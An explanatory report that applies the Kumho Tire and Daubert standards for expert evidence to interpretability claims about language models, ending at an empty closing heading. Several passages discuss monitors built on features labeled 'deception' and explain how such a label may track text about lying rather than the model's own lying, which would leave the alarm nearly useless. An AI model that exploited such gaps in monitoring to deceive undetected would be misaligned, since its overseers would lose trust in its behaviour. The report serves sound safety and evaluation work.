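# Kumho Tire and AI interpretability: judging the people and models that explain neural networks

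## Expert evidence and the interpretation of neural networks

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behavior by examining the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer. A researcher may identify a component inside a language model and report that "this feature represents deception." Others then have to decide whether to rely on that report. A company might use the feature to trigger an alarm whenever the model seems about to deceive a user. A regulator might accept the finding as part of a model's safety file. Neither can check the finding just by looking at the component, which is a pattern of numbers that the researcher labeled "deception."

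Courts have long faced a similar problem with expert witnesses, who interpret things a jury cannot read for itself, such as an X-ray or a burst tire. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the US Supreme Court held that judges must check the reliability of all expert testimony, including testimony based on skill and experience rather than science. An AI company deciding whether to trust its own researchers can use the standards judges have developed over decades of evaluating experts, although federal evidence law does not bind that decision.

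### From activations to explanations

A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. Each number it computes along the way is called an activation. When a language model processes the word "keys" in the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table," a single layer might produce 4,000 activations that encode, among other things, that the word is plural. Usually, no single activation tracks only plurals. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists this among the field's main obstacles, noting that one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so its activity has several possible readings.

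Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to untangle the list. This is a small additional network, and it works in two steps. An encoder converts the activations, x, into a much longer list, f, of perhaps 50,000 entries, nearly all of them zero for any given word. A decoder then tries to rebuild x from the few entries that are not zero. Each entry fᵢ has its own fixed pattern of activations, dᵢ, and the rebuilt version is the weighted sum x̂ = Σ fᵢdᵢ, plus a constant. In the standard form, training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

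‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term penalizes rebuilding x badly, and the second penalizes using many entries, or large ones. The researcher chooses λ to set the balance between the two. Each entry in the long list is a feature. In the example, feature 21,407 might have the value 0 on "the" and "cabinet" and 6.2 on "keys". The formula contains no reference to plurals or any other concept, so someone has to work out what each feature means after training.

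To label a feature, an analyst usually pulls up the passages on which it was most active. Suppose the highlighted words are "keys", "dogs" and "windows". The analyst writes "plural nouns", but "words ending in s" fits the same passages just as well. To tell the two apart, the analyst would have to test the feature on "children", a plural that doesn't end in s, and "bus", a singular that does. Whether anyone runs that test depends on the analyst. The label "deception" can be ambiguous in the same way, because a feature that is active on passages full of lies might track the model's own lying or any text about lying, including crime novels. An alarm meant to detect the model's lying would be close to useless if it relied on the second kind of feature.

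A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out a computation. In the example sentence, the model has to give "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the singular noun "cabinet" comes right before the verb. An analyst might propose that the plural-noun feature becomes active at "keys", that an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in a text) carries the result to the word before the verb, and that a later component raises the probability of "are". The analyst can test part of this account by setting the feature to zero and checking whether the probability of "are" falls relative to "is". Such causal evidence is central to the field because, as *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, defines it, the aim is to find the components whose activations cause a particular behavior. If the relative probability falls, the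 feature matters to the choice of verb, but "plural nouns" could still be the wrong name for it, since a feature for words ending in s would give the same result on this sentence.

A sparse autoencoder may have more features than people have time to label, so researchers also use language models to label them. One model, the explainer, receives passages with the feature's value beside each word and returns a phrase such as "plural nouns". Another model, the scorer, grades the phrase by using it to predict where the feature will be active. The explainer does the work of a human analyst and can reach a label through the same faulty reasoning.

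There is also no official specification for checking a finished explanation. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers in the field do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". *Unboxing the Black Box* treats it as a key challenge to distinguish explanations that match the model's computations from stories that people have imposed on those computations.

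### Rule 702 and the judge as gatekeeper

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert testimony in US federal courts. A witness may qualify as an expert through experience or skill as well as through formal education. The party that offers the testimony, called the proponent, must then show the judge that each of four things is more likely than not. In the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023) they are, in substance:

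- (a) the expert's specialized knowledge will help the judge or jury to understand the evidence or settle a disputed fact;
- (b) the testimony rests on enough facts or data;
- (c) it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- (d) the opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the case.

An amendment added the phrase "more likely than not" to Federal Rule of Evidence 702 on December 1, 2023. The Supreme Court had already applied this standard of proof, known as a preponderance of the evidence, to questions of admissibility. But many trial courts had been letting experts testify and leaving the jury to decide whether the experts had enough data or had applied their methods properly. The committee that drafted the amendment called this an incorrect application of the rule and put the standard into the text to stop it.

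The amendment also reworded (d) to stress that an opinion must stay within what the method can support. In its note, the committee singles out forensic experts. It says they should avoid claiming complete certainty when their methods are subjective, and that the judge should, where possible, receive an estimate of the method's error rate. If an analyst had read twenty passages and testified that a feature "represents deception", the testimony could fail under (b) and (d) before the court even considered whether sparse autoencoders are reliable.

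Under the preponderance standard, the proponent must show that it is more likely than not that the expert's method is reliable and that the expert applied it reliably. This does not mean that a method passes if it is right 51% of the time. The proponent also does not have to prove that the expert's opinion is correct, which would be a higher bar, according to the U.S. Code notes. A judge can therefore admit two experts who contradict each other and let the jury choose between them.

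The judge makes this decision before the jury hears the opinion, which is why lawyers speak of the judge as a gatekeeper. The role comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which families claimed that the anti-nausea drug Bendectin had caused birth defects. Before that case, many federal courts had asked only whether scientists in the relevant field generally accepted a method. A judge could answer that, in the words of the National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter in the standard manual for federal judges, by counting heads. *Daubert* obliged judges to examine the method themselves. Chief Justice Rehnquist objected that this would turn them into "amateur scientists". To help them, the Court offered a list of considerations, which lawyers usually count as four:

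1. Testing: can anyone test the technique, and has anyone done so?
2. Peer review: have other specialists examined it, and has a journal published it?
3. Error: how often does it give wrong answers, and do any standards control its use?
4. Acceptance: does the relevant scientific community generally accept it?

The National Academies chapter lists five factors because it separates standards from error rates. No single factor decides the matter, and judges have added others. One comes from *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), in which experts blamed a man's lung cancer on industrial chemicals called PCBs. Their evidence included a study of infant mice that had developed a different cancer. The Supreme Court found the gap between such data and the experts' conclusion too wide. There is a similar gap between "active on these passages" and "represents deception", and an analyst needs further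 evidence to cross it.

Even with these requirements, Rule 702 does not oblige the judge to rule on reliability unless the other side objects, and the committee observed in 2000 that rejecting expert testimony was the exception.

### Reliability and agreement

Courts call a method reliable if it can be trusted to give right answers, which scientists would call validity. Researchers commonly call a measurement reliable if it gives the same result when someone repeats it. In this report, "legal reliability" means the court's sense of the word, and "agreement" means the extent to which analysts, or one analyst on two occasions, reach the same judgment, right or wrong.

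Analysts can agree with each other every time and still be wrong. Suppose two analysts trained in the same laboratory and learned to read only the ten passages on which a feature is most active. They are then given 100 features that respond to quirks of spelling. Each time, both overlook the spelling and name the same meaning, one that the ten highlighted words happen to share. A study that measured only their agreement would give them a perfect score, even though they were wrong about all 100 features. Two copies of one language model could produce the same result.

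An outsider can learn more about two analysts' accuracy from their disagreement than from their agreement. If they give a feature incompatible labels, at least one of them is wrong. So if they conflict on a share d of the features, their average accuracy is at most 1 − d/2. If they conflict on 40% of features, for example, it is at most 80%. Agreement does not guarantee a minimum accuracy, because analysts who agree on every feature could have any accuracy from zero to 100%.

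*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) shows how low the cap can fall for circuits. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to file documents describing how those systems reach decisions, and Mahale asked whether a circuit could serve as evidence in such a file. The study simulates competent analysts who apply the same tool to the same model but choose different settings, each defensible from published practice. They examine how GPT-2 small, an early language model, performs one well-studied task. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a claim about the model. The claims differed in 73.2% of pairs, and the most common claim came from only 41.1% of the combinations that produced one. If at most one of the rival claims is true, at most 41.1% of those combinations found it.

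Standardizing the settings is an obvious way to reduce some of that conflict. Fixing the most influential setting, the metric used to evaluate a circuit, lowered the figure to 59.4%. Holding the circuit's size constant and leaving size out of the claim lowered it to 27.1%. These numbers come from one task on one small, old model, with a program standing in for the analysts, so they don't estimate how often human researchers disagree. But they are a reason not to assume that two careful people using the same tool will find the same circuit.

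### What courts have decided so far

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on testimony in which an analyst reads a model's internals and says what they represent. A ruling may have been missed, since trial judges settle many evidence disputes in short orders that attract little notice, but the lack of one would be unsurprising. In *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the same judges' manual, Baker and Hobart (2025) describe the case law on AI in general as limited, and add that even when more precedents exist, courts will still have to examine each system on its own facts.

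Existing rulings concern the output of AI systems. The law firm Morvillo Abramowitz's *AI Takes the Stand* describes the results as mixed. In *In re Celsius Network LLC*, the court excluded AI-generated evidence, and the firm groups the case with others in which experts had failed to verify the output or explain their method. Other courts have admitted such evidence when its proponents laid a proper foundation. In a New York lawsuit over an axe, an expert had concluded that a pin should hold the head to the handle. After finishing his report, he asked ChatGPT a similar question and got a matching answer. According to Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Experts Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design*, the judge refused to exclude him and saw "little risk" that the chatbot had impaired his judgment. The agreement between the expert and ChatGPT is weak evidence that either was right.

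Furman (2026), writing for the committee that drafts changes to the rules, makes clear in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that Rule 702 already applies when a testifying expert uses AI to reach a conclusion. A researcher whose testimony relied on labels written by a language model would therefore have to defend the labels too. It is uncertain how the rules apply when a party offers AI output without an expert. The committee drafted a new Rule 707 to apply Rule 702's four requirements to such output, but decided in May 2026 to hold the draft back for further study. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes, in an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), that the proposal did not survive public comment. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing"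 the whole project. The rule may not be urgently needed yet, at least for generative AI. In testimony that the U.S. Courts (2026) published for a January hearing, one witness reported finding no case in which a party had tried to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert.

The draft has no legal force, but the note Furman attached to it addresses AI systems whose results nobody can explain. In most such cases, the court should find that the proponent has not shown the method to be reliable. The proponent can still show reliability by having an expert explain how the system was trained and by producing evidence, such as validation studies, that its error rate is low. An analyst, human or machine, who reads twenty passages and writes the label "deception" can similarly earn trust by explaining how the passages support that label or, failing that, through a record of past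 labels that someone has checked against the right answers.

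## How the Supreme Court judged a tire expert's inspection

Dennis Carlson, the expert in *Kumho Tire*, had examined many burst tires but had no record of his conclusions being checked. The courts had to decide whether his experience and reasoning were enough to admit his testimony.

The right rear tire of Patrick Carmichael's minivan blew out on an Alabama interstate on July 6, 1993. The van overturned, killing one of the eight people inside and injuring the other seven. The family sued Kumho, which had made the tire, and its distributor. Under Alabama law an accident does not prove that a product was defective, so the family needed positive evidence of a defect, and their tire expert, Carlson, was their only source of it. In *Carmichael v. Samyang Tires, Inc*, the trial judge, Butler (1996), wrote that Carlson had a master's degree in mechanical engineering, had worked on tire design at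 Michelin for ten years, and had later worked as a consultant on tire failures. The defendants challenged those credentials, but Butler assumed that Carlson was qualified and examined his reasoning instead.

### From four signs to a defect

A steel-belted tire has an inner body called the carcass, with steel belts around it and the tread on the outside. Carlson said that the tread of this tire had separated from the carcass before the accident and that the separation caused the blowout. The justices treated this as undisputed. They also accepted his premise that the tread and carcass should stay bonded for a significant time even after the tread depth has worn away, so wear alone would not normally explain the separation.

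The parties disagreed about what did explain it. Justice Stephen Breyer set out Carlson's answer in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd., et al., Petitioners v. Patrick Carmichael* (1999). In outline, it runs:

1. A separation ordinarily comes from a defect unless a kind of abuse called overdeflection caused it. Overdeflection means running a tire with too little air or too much weight, which generates heat that can destroy the bond.
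2. Overdeflection bad enough to separate the tread leaves physical signs. There are four: more wear on the tread's shoulder than along its center, a groove where the tire's bead (the wire loop at its inner edge) has pressed too hard against the wheel, discolored or deteriorated sidewalls, and marks on the rim flange, the part of the wheel that rests against the tire's side.
3. If a tire has fewer than two of these signs, and nothing points to a rarer cause, a defect caused the separation.
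4. This tire had fewer than two, so it was defective.

Carlson found no direct trace of a defect. He inferred one by elimination, and he was confident that his list of causes was complete: "besides nuclear war that's about all there is that causes tire failure." Butler accepted elimination as a method, provided the expert had a sound way of ruling out the other causes.

That condition is hard to meet, even for an inspector who judges most tires correctly. Suppose that abuse causes 80 of every 100 separations and defects cause the other 20. An inspector recognizes every defective tire but mistakes a fifth of the abused ones for defective. He judges 84 of the 100 tires correctly, but he blames a defect 36 times and is wrong in 16 of those cases. So an expert who argues by elimination needs to know how often he misses the cause he is eliminating, and nobody knew the corresponding figures for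 Carlson.

The tire was difficult to assess. Kumho had made it in 1988, and nobody knew its service history. Carmichael had bought the van used, with almost 89,000 miles on it, and had driven about 7,000 more in two months. The tread had been 11/32 of an inch deep when new. By Carlson's account, it had worn down to 3/32 in some places and to nothing in others. The tire also had at least two badly repaired punctures, and a bad repair can produce heat. Carlson conceded that he could see some trace of all four signs of overdeflection, but he discounted each one.

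| Sign of overdeflection | What Carlson conceded | Why he discounted it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wear on the shoulder | Present to a limited degree | It was mainly on one shoulder, and overdeflection would wear both |
| Bead groove | Some signs | Most tires have some grooving |
| Sidewall deterioration | Some discoloration | He did not consider it significant |
| Rim flange marks | A few | He considered them normal |

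A reader who counted the signs would get four and conclude that someone had abused the tire. Carlson got fewer than two because he decided, sign by sign, that what he saw was too slight or had another cause. His testimony therefore combined a method claim and a skill claim. A method claim is that a stated procedure gives correct answers when someone follows it, and Carlson's procedure was the rule about two signs. A skill claim is that a particular person judges correctly where the procedure leaves room for choice, such as whether a faint groove counts as a sign. Carlson's conclusion about this tire depended almost entirely on the skill claim. Breyer drew much the same distinction between an "explicit theory" and an "implicit proposition" about what Carlson could tell by looking and touching.

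### What undermined him

When lawyers asked how he could tell an overdeflected tire from one that only looked overdeflected, Carlson repeatedly answered that the analysis was subjective. His answer was probably honest, but it gave the judge nothing to examine. In one exchange that Butler reproduced, a lawyer suggested that the analysis was just the analyst's subjective opinion, and Carlson replied that it was subjective "if you have the knowledge and experience to analyze those factors."

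Carlson also could not say whether the tire had traveled more than 10,000 miles, or 20,000, or 50,000. The most he would say with any certainty was about 6,000. The U.S. Supreme Court thought a judge could reasonably wonder how someone could interpret tiny differences in wear across a tread but not tell a tire with under 10,000 miles from one with over 50,000. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that his judgment about abuse was unreliable, since a person might be poor at estimating mileage and still good at recognizing abuse. Carlson had no evidence that he was good at recognizing abuse.

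The tire expert testified that to know whether a bead groove was abnormal, he would ideally look at a lot of similar tires, and that he had not looked at many tires like this one. He also discounted the shoulder wear because it appeared mostly on one side, but the opposing expert's measurements, which apparently nobody disputed, showed more wear along both shoulders than along the center.

Another problem was that Carlson signed his opinion before he saw the tire. His employer, George Edwards, had been the family's first expert. Edwards examined the tire, photographed it and blamed a defect, then became too ill to testify. Carlson took over the case, reviewed the photographs and, according to Butler, adopted Edwards's report "almost verbatim as his own." He first saw the tire on the morning of his deposition, the session in which lawyers question a witness under oath before trial. The Supreme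 Court said the inspection lasted a few hours, while the appeals judge, Birch (1997), in *Carmichael v. Samyang Tire, Inc*, wrote that it began about one hour before the deposition. On either account, the inspection could have changed Carlson's mind, but he began it with a signed opinion to defend.

The signed report also gave a different reason for concluding that the tire had not been overloaded or underinflated. It relied on the normal marks from the rim flange, not on the tire showing fewer than two of the four signs. An expert may find better reasons later, but when the reason changes and the conclusion doesn't, the stated rule may not have produced the conclusion.

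An experienced person can be right without being able to say why, so a track record could have helped answer each of these points, but Carlson had none. He told the lawyers that he did not know his method's error rate, and he admitted that he did not know whether his past analyses had been right. Butler found no evidence that Carlson or anyone else had tried the method in a laboratory on tires whose history was known. Carlson also could not name a test that would confirm or refute his reading of this tire. Adhesion tests exist, but he thought an accident would make their results dubious. He agreed that cutting the tire open might have revealed more, but he had not done it.

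### Two courts disagree about experience

Butler excluded the testimony in April 1996 without a hearing, after reading about 520 pages of Carlson's depositions in the case and another 670 from a different one. All four *Daubert* factors counted against the testimony. Without it, the family had no evidence of a defect, so Butler ended the case before trial.

The family asked Butler to reconsider, arguing that he had applied the factors too rigidly. He agreed that the factors were only illustrations and looked again for anything else in Carlson's favor, but he found nothing, and the family's lawyers had suggested nothing. The US government supported Kumho in a 1998 brief to the Supreme Court, *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael*. In it, Waxman, Hunger and colleagues quote Butler's explanation that he had rejected the way Carlson reached his conclusions, without judging whether they were valid.

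The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed Butler in December 1997. Birch held that *Daubert* covers only experts who apply scientific principles, not those who rely on "skill- or experience-based observation." He borrowed an example from another appeals court, in which an aeronautical engineer could explain how a bumblebee flies without ever having seen one, while a beekeeper with no scientific training could testify that bumblebees always take off into the wind because he has watched many of them do it. Birch thought an experienced mechanic who reads the burns on a spark plug was an even closer match to Carlson, since the mechanic may know no physics or chemistry. On this view, Carlson was relying on experience, and Butler had made a legal error by judging him as a scientist.

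Birch sent the case back for Butler to decide, without the *Daubert* factors, whether Carlson's testimony was reliable enough for a jury to hear. He called some of the criticisms of it "potentially troubling," but noted that many of them might also apply to the manufacturer's own expert, who had relied on the same marks on the same tire. The disagreement between the two courts was fairly narrow. Both thought that a judge must check an experienced witness's testimony, but they differed over whether the judge could do so by asking about tests, publications, error rates and acceptance.

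The government's brief has the best answer to the beekeeper example. Waxman and colleagues point out that the beekeeper reports only what bees do. If he explained why they do it, whether from instinct or training, he would need a method for inferring the cause from what he observed. Carlson's whole testimony was about a cause. A judge could ask whether industry tests support the mechanic's way of reading spark plugs, or whether it appears in repair manuals, some of which illustrate patterns of wear. An analyst who reports where a feature was active is like the beekeeper, but one who says what it represents needs a method to support that inference, as Carlson did.

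### Why the Court drew no line between science and skill

The Supreme Court reversed the Eleventh Circuit on March 23, 1999, and all nine justices agreed on the legal question. Their first reason was the wording of Rule 702, which then allowed testimony based on "scientific, technical, or other specialized knowledge." In *Daubert* the Court had derived the reliability requirement from the word "knowledge", which applies to all three kinds of expertise. *Daubert* had discussed only scientific knowledge because the experts in that case were scientists.

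Another reason was that the law lets experts give opinions, even about things they never observed, while ordinary witnesses generally have to stick to what they saw or heard. The law allows this on the assumption that an expert's opinion has a reliable basis in the knowledge and experience of a discipline. A tire analyst gets the same privilege as a chemist, so the justices saw no reason to excuse the analyst from needing that basis.

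The Court also doubted that judges could apply the distinction. Engineering rests on science, and scientific theory may depend on observation and on well-engineered machinery. Every kind of expert uses general truths drawn from specialized experience to draw conclusions from observations. For example, Carlson relied on experience to recognize a worn tire, but his claim that heat breaks the bond between tread and carcass is physics and chemistry. Screening only testimony labeled scientific would also have rewarded experts for disowning their methods. Waxman and colleagues quote an earlier court's view that it would be "exactly backwards" to let experts escape screening by saying they had used no particular method.

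A judge need not put every expert through the same test. Kumho's lawyer had told the justices that the *Daubert* questions were always relevant, but they said the factors may or may not fit, depending on the issue, the expertise and the subject of the testimony. Breyer's example was a perfume tester who can distinguish 140 odors at a sniff. No one would expect the tester to have a published theory, but a judge might usefully ask whether the tester had prepared in a way that others in the field would accept. The law professor Berger, in *The Supreme Court's Trilogy on the Admissibility of Expert Testimony*, observes that this is much less rigid than demanding objective proof that perfume testers can do what they claim. It also seems an oddly weak question for this example, since it would be easy to test the tester with unmarked bottles. Elsewhere in the opinion, the Court said that a judge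 may ask how often an engineer's experience-based method has produced wrong results.

The Court acknowledged that general acceptance by an expert's colleagues does not help to show that testimony is reliable when the discipline itself is unreliable, and it gave astrology and necromancy as examples. Berger notes that the justices gave no guidance on how to recognize an unreliable discipline that is less notorious than astrology. She also cites an example closer to ordinary expertise, voiceprints, a technique for identifying speakers. Courts went on admitting them until a group of lawyers discovered that the same two or three experts had vouched for the technique's "general acceptance" every time.

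### The same level of intellectual rigor

The Court said that the judge's screening should make certain that an expert, whether relying on studies or personal experience, uses in court "the same level of intellectual rigor" as experts in the field use in their ordinary work. It gave this purpose in place of a checklist. The National Academies chapter calls this the opinion's "bottom-line standard" for experts who are not scientists.

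Berger traces the phrase to two 1996 opinions by Judge Richard Posner, which illustrate its meaning better than *Kumho Tire* does. In *Rosen v. Ciba-Geigy*, a heavy smoker with serious heart disease kept smoking while wearing a nicotine patch and had a heart attack on the third day. A distinguished cardiologist blamed the patch, but he did not explain how three days of extra nicotine could set off an attack, and he cited no research that had identified such an effect. Posner thought that a guess from someone with his expertise deserved careful attention, but did not belong in a courtroom.

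In *Braun v. Lorillard*, a man with mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, blamed the asbestos in his cigarettes' filters. Experts who regularly tested human tissue found none in his lungs. His lawyers then hired a man who tested building materials and had never tested human or animal tissue. He reported finding the asbestos with a high-temperature technique that tissue specialists did not use, and he did not know what methods they did use. Posner wrote that an expert may depart from the customary technique but must have grounds that fit the methods of the expert's own scientific community. An expert can therefore pass the rigor test even if few others accept the method, by knowing the standard method and giving a good reason for departing from it.

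In *Kumho Tire*, the Court compared Carlson's testimony with the work he used to do for Michelin. No one had argued that, if he had still worked there, he would have told the company on the same grounds that a similar tire was defective. The comparison is useful because a paid witness faces less pressure to be right than an employee does. If a manufacturer changes its production process because of an employee's mistaken diagnosis, it loses money, and someone will probably want to know why.

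The test judges an expert's work against the ordinary practice of the field, so it works only if that practice is good. The remark about astrology covers the extreme case of a field with no reliable methods, and Berger reads the opinion as leaving judges free to question whether a field's standard method is sound.

### This tire, and more than the expert's word

The family's lawyers defended inspection as a method, saying that other tire experts inspect tires by sight and touch and that Carlson had done so for years. The U.S. Supreme Court did not dispute this. It accepted that qualified people can often identify abuse by looking at a tire, and that an expert may draw conclusions from extensive experience. But the question before the trial judge was "specific, not general." He had to decide whether Carlson could reliably determine why this particular tire had failed. The tire was old, bald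 in places and badly patched, and it showed every sign of abuse, though only faintly.

An inspector's skill may be adequate for easy cases but not for hard ones. He might recognize a grossly overloaded tire every time, yet do no better than chance on a tire with slight traces of every sign of overloading. The justices found no indication in the record that other experts used Carlson's two-sign rule, or that they normally made distinctions as fine as his between wear on one shoulder and wear on two. Engineers had published research on tire flaws, including a paper on grooving and rim abrasion as indicators of overdeflection, but no one cited work that validated his approach. The Court concluded that his testimony fell outside the range where experts might reasonably differ and a jury should choose between them.

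The same approach can let an expert in. Carlson's defeat in 1999 did not make him an unreliable witness on every tire or every question. He later appeared for Devon Davenport in a suit against Goodyear, filed in 2015, about another tire failure. Goodyear moved to exclude him, and the court granted the motion in part and denied it in part in its *Order and Opinion*.

The only remaining support for Carlson's method in *Kumho Tire* was his own assurance that it was accurate. The justices applied a rule from the Supreme Court's *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the case about PCBs and lung cancer. A judge need not admit an opinion that is connected to the data "only by the *ipse dixit* of the expert", Latin for "he himself said it." Joiner's experts relied on the study of infant mice and four studies of people, mostly groups of workers. *Joiner* recounts that researchers in two of these four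 studies were unwilling to suggest a link between PCBs and lung cancer. Another study concerned a particular mineral oil, and the last involved workers exposed to many other possible carcinogens. The experts said that the evidence supported their conclusion, but did not show how.

Experts may go beyond their data, and most useful ones do, but *Joiner* requires them to show how they reached their conclusions. Waxman and colleagues say that a witness who relies on experience must explain, "step-by-step", how that experience reliably leads to the conclusion. Carlson had not done so for his two-sign rule, or for his decision that four faint signs amounted to fewer than two.

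### What the separate opinions add

The justices upheld Carlson's exclusion without finding that the tire was sound, or even that every judge would have had to exclude him. Appeals courts review rulings on expert testimony for abuse of discretion, which means they overturn a ruling only if it was unreasonable. The Court applied that standard to a trial judge's choice of how to test an expert, as well as to the decision to admit or exclude the testimony. As a result, Berger notes, two judges may treat similar experts differently and both be upheld on appeal.

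Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justices Sandra Day O'Connor and Clarence Thomas, agreed with the whole opinion but wanted to limit the discretion it gave judges. Judges may choose among reasonable ways of excluding "expertise that is *fausse* and science that is junky", he wrote, but they may not abandon the job or do it badly. The *Daubert* factors are "not holy writ", but ignoring one of them could be unreasonable in a particular case. For instance, a judge who never asked about an expert's error rate might be abusing that discretion if the rate would be easy to measure.

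All nine justices agreed on the rule for skilled witnesses, but Justice John Paul Stevens dissented from the Court's decision to rule on Carlson's testimony. Kumho had asked only whether a trial judge may consider the *Daubert* factors when evaluating an engineer's testimony. Deciding whether this judge had used them properly required studying the record, which Stevens thought the Eleventh Circuit could do more efficiently. He did not defend Carlson, and he called the majority's analysis of the facts "well-reasoned."

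### Questions for any skilled observer

Carlson's difficulties suggest questions that anyone can ask before relying on an expert's judgment from an inspection, such as an analyst's report that a feature in a language model represents deception.

- **What is the exact claim?** An analyst who labels features for plural nouns correctly may still be unable to tell a feature that tracks the model's own lying from one that tracks stories about liars.
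- **What are the steps from the observation to the conclusion?** "I have looked at thousands of features" describes the analyst and leaves the label unexplained.
- **How did the analyst rule out the alternatives?** If the label won by elimination, someone should ask how often that analyst wrongly eliminates the true explanation.
- **What happened to the evidence on the other side?** Perhaps the feature was also active on several recipes. The analyst needs a reason for setting them aside that would apply equally to passages that fit the label.
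- **Did the analyst choose the criteria before seeing the result?** A label that survives a change of criteria may have come from somewhere else.
- **How many comparable cases has the analyst seen?** Activity on passages about lying means little if hundreds of unrelated features are active on them too.
- **Would the analyst act on the label at work?** Someone who would not build an alarm on it should not offer it to a regulator as established.
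- **How often has the analyst been wrong, and how did anyone find out?** Carlson could not answer either half of this question after years of examining tires.

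## When experience is a good reason to trust a judgment

The Supreme Court accepted that an expert may draw conclusions from experience, but it said little about how to tell whether the expert has learned from that experience or only become confident. Lawyers and psychologists have both worked on this problem, and they largely agree that learning from experience depends on whether people find out when they are wrong.

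### What an experienced witness must explain

The rules committee amended Rule 702 in 2000, the year after *Kumho Tire*. Its explanatory note, which the U.S. Code reprints, denies any intention to shut out witnesses who rely on experience. In some fields, the committee observed, experience is the main or only basis for a great deal of reliable testimony. But a witness who relies mainly on experience has to explain:

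- how that experience leads to the conclusion;
- why it is a sufficient basis for the opinion;
- how the witness has reliably applied it to the facts.

The committee added that the more subjective and controversial an expert's inquiry is, the more likely it is that the judge should exclude the testimony.

One of the committee's examples is a law enforcement agent who interprets code words in drug deals. The agent's principle is that dealers regularly use code words to hide what they are doing, and the method is to use long experience to interpret their conversations. If the principle and method are reliable and the agent applies them reliably, the court should admit the testimony.

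It is hard to establish that they are reliable. An agent who has listened to thousands of calls may have learned what the words mean. Another may have guessed a meaning early on and read it into every call since. Both could give the three explanations with equal sincerity. Events after the calls would be more informative. If an agent took "shirts" to mean cocaine, and colleagues then stopped the car and found a trunk full of shirts, that would be evidence that the agent had misread the word.

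According to the U.S. Code, the committee also listed factors that courts had found useful, including whether the expert's field "is known to reach reliable results" for the type of opinion in question. This factor is about the field rather than the witness, but someone still has to find out whether the field's results are reliable.

### The cook and the cookbook

In 2003, two Seton Hall University law professors, Denbeaux and Risinger, took up that problem in *Kumho Tire and Expert Reliability*. They explain the difference between a method claim and a skill claim by imagining a cook who writes a cookbook from experience. Many of the recipes call for "a significant amount" of some ingredient. If the cook promises good food to anyone who follows the book, we need a reason to believe the recipes are sound. If the food also depends on the cook's sense of how much is significant, we need a reason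 to trust that sense. Evidence for one claim is weak support for the other, because a gifted cook can write a bad cookbook.

Carlson applied a two-sign rule, but he relied on his own judgment when he decided that four faint signs were insignificant. Denbeaux and Risinger describe how researchers could test the rule by running tires to failure on machines fitted with meters and looking for marks that reveal the tires' original condition. To test Carlson's judgment, someone would have to give him tires with known histories and record his conclusions.

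A claim of skill also has a scope. Denbeaux and Risinger describe a mechanic whom Ford trained on Taurus engines and who has worked on nothing else for five years. His expertise clearly extends beyond the individual engines he has touched, because others from the same assembly line are nearly identical. It is harder to say whether it extends to all Ford engines, or to all gasoline engines. A narrow scope makes his judgments more trustworthy, but if courts draw it too narrowly, no expert will ever qualify to judge the engine in dispute. Denbeaux and Risinger would let the scope depend partly on which other experts are available. For example, a court could insist on a specialist for a Wankel rotary engine, unless none were available.

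For Carlson, they settle on a claim about very old and very worn tires. They don't limit it to tires with exactly two bad repairs, because no one would ever have tested such a narrow claim.

### What an astrologer could also offer

Denbeaux and Risinger reject an expert's own confidence as evidence because people are so good at deceiving themselves. They propose what they call the astrology test, under which any reason an expert offers for trust must be one that an astrologer could not plausibly offer too.

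Denbeaux and Risinger picked astrology because the Supreme Court had named it as an unreliable discipline and because it still has practitioners, publications and professional groups. An astrologer can truthfully claim to have long experience, published work and the acceptance of colleagues, and to follow the profession's standards, and can take as much care over a court case as over a private client. Denbeaux and Risinger consider this the main weakness of both the general acceptance factor and the requirement of equal intellectual rigor.

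The test shows that a judge can't use these credentials to tell a surgeon from an astrologer, and so needs something else. People with only these credentials may still be right, since good surgeons also have long experience and the respect of their colleagues. The committee's three explanations have the same limitation if a witness can provide them by talking fluently about training and practice.

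### Two conditions for trusting untested experience

Denbeaux and Risinger find two things that could distinguish them: scientific testing and practical success. Testing takes priority when someone has done it properly, but it is expensive, and many practical skills have never had it. So they ask when practical success can take its place. For experts who claim to determine specific facts, they set two conditions:

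1. In ordinary practice, most cases produce unmistakably right or wrong results.
2. Wrong results bring a penalty that the practitioner generally cannot escape.

When both conditions hold, it is reasonable to think people may have developed a reliable skill, even if they can't explain it. The professors mention cooks, beekeepers and chicken sexers, who sort newly hatched chicks into males and females. A cook who oversalts the soup learns of the mistake the same evening. But the conditions are necessary, not sufficient, and other facts about the work may still undermine the skill.

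Carlson met neither. After he examined a tire, he had no independent way to learn whether it had left the factory with a defect. The tires he misjudged looked no different afterward from the ones he got right, so he could not suffer for his mistakes or learn from them. Another ten years of the same work would have given him more unchecked conclusions. His time at Michelin may have taught him more, but his side never showed that he had learned there to tell abuse from a defect in a worn-out tire.

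Winning in court doesn't show that an expert's judgment was right, because the jury doesn't know the answer either and may have relied on the expert. Denbeaux and Risinger recount a failure involving bite marks. In 1975 a California court admitted testimony matching a defendant's teeth to an unusually clear bite, though it conceded that there was no established science of such identifications. An Illinois court then relied partly on that decision in a murder case where the evidence was much less clear, even though four forensic dentists testified that such positive identifications were unreliable. The defendant was convicted and served almost twenty years. There is good evidence that another man committed the murder, and at least one forensic dentist judged that man's teeth to be as good a match.

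### When only a test will do

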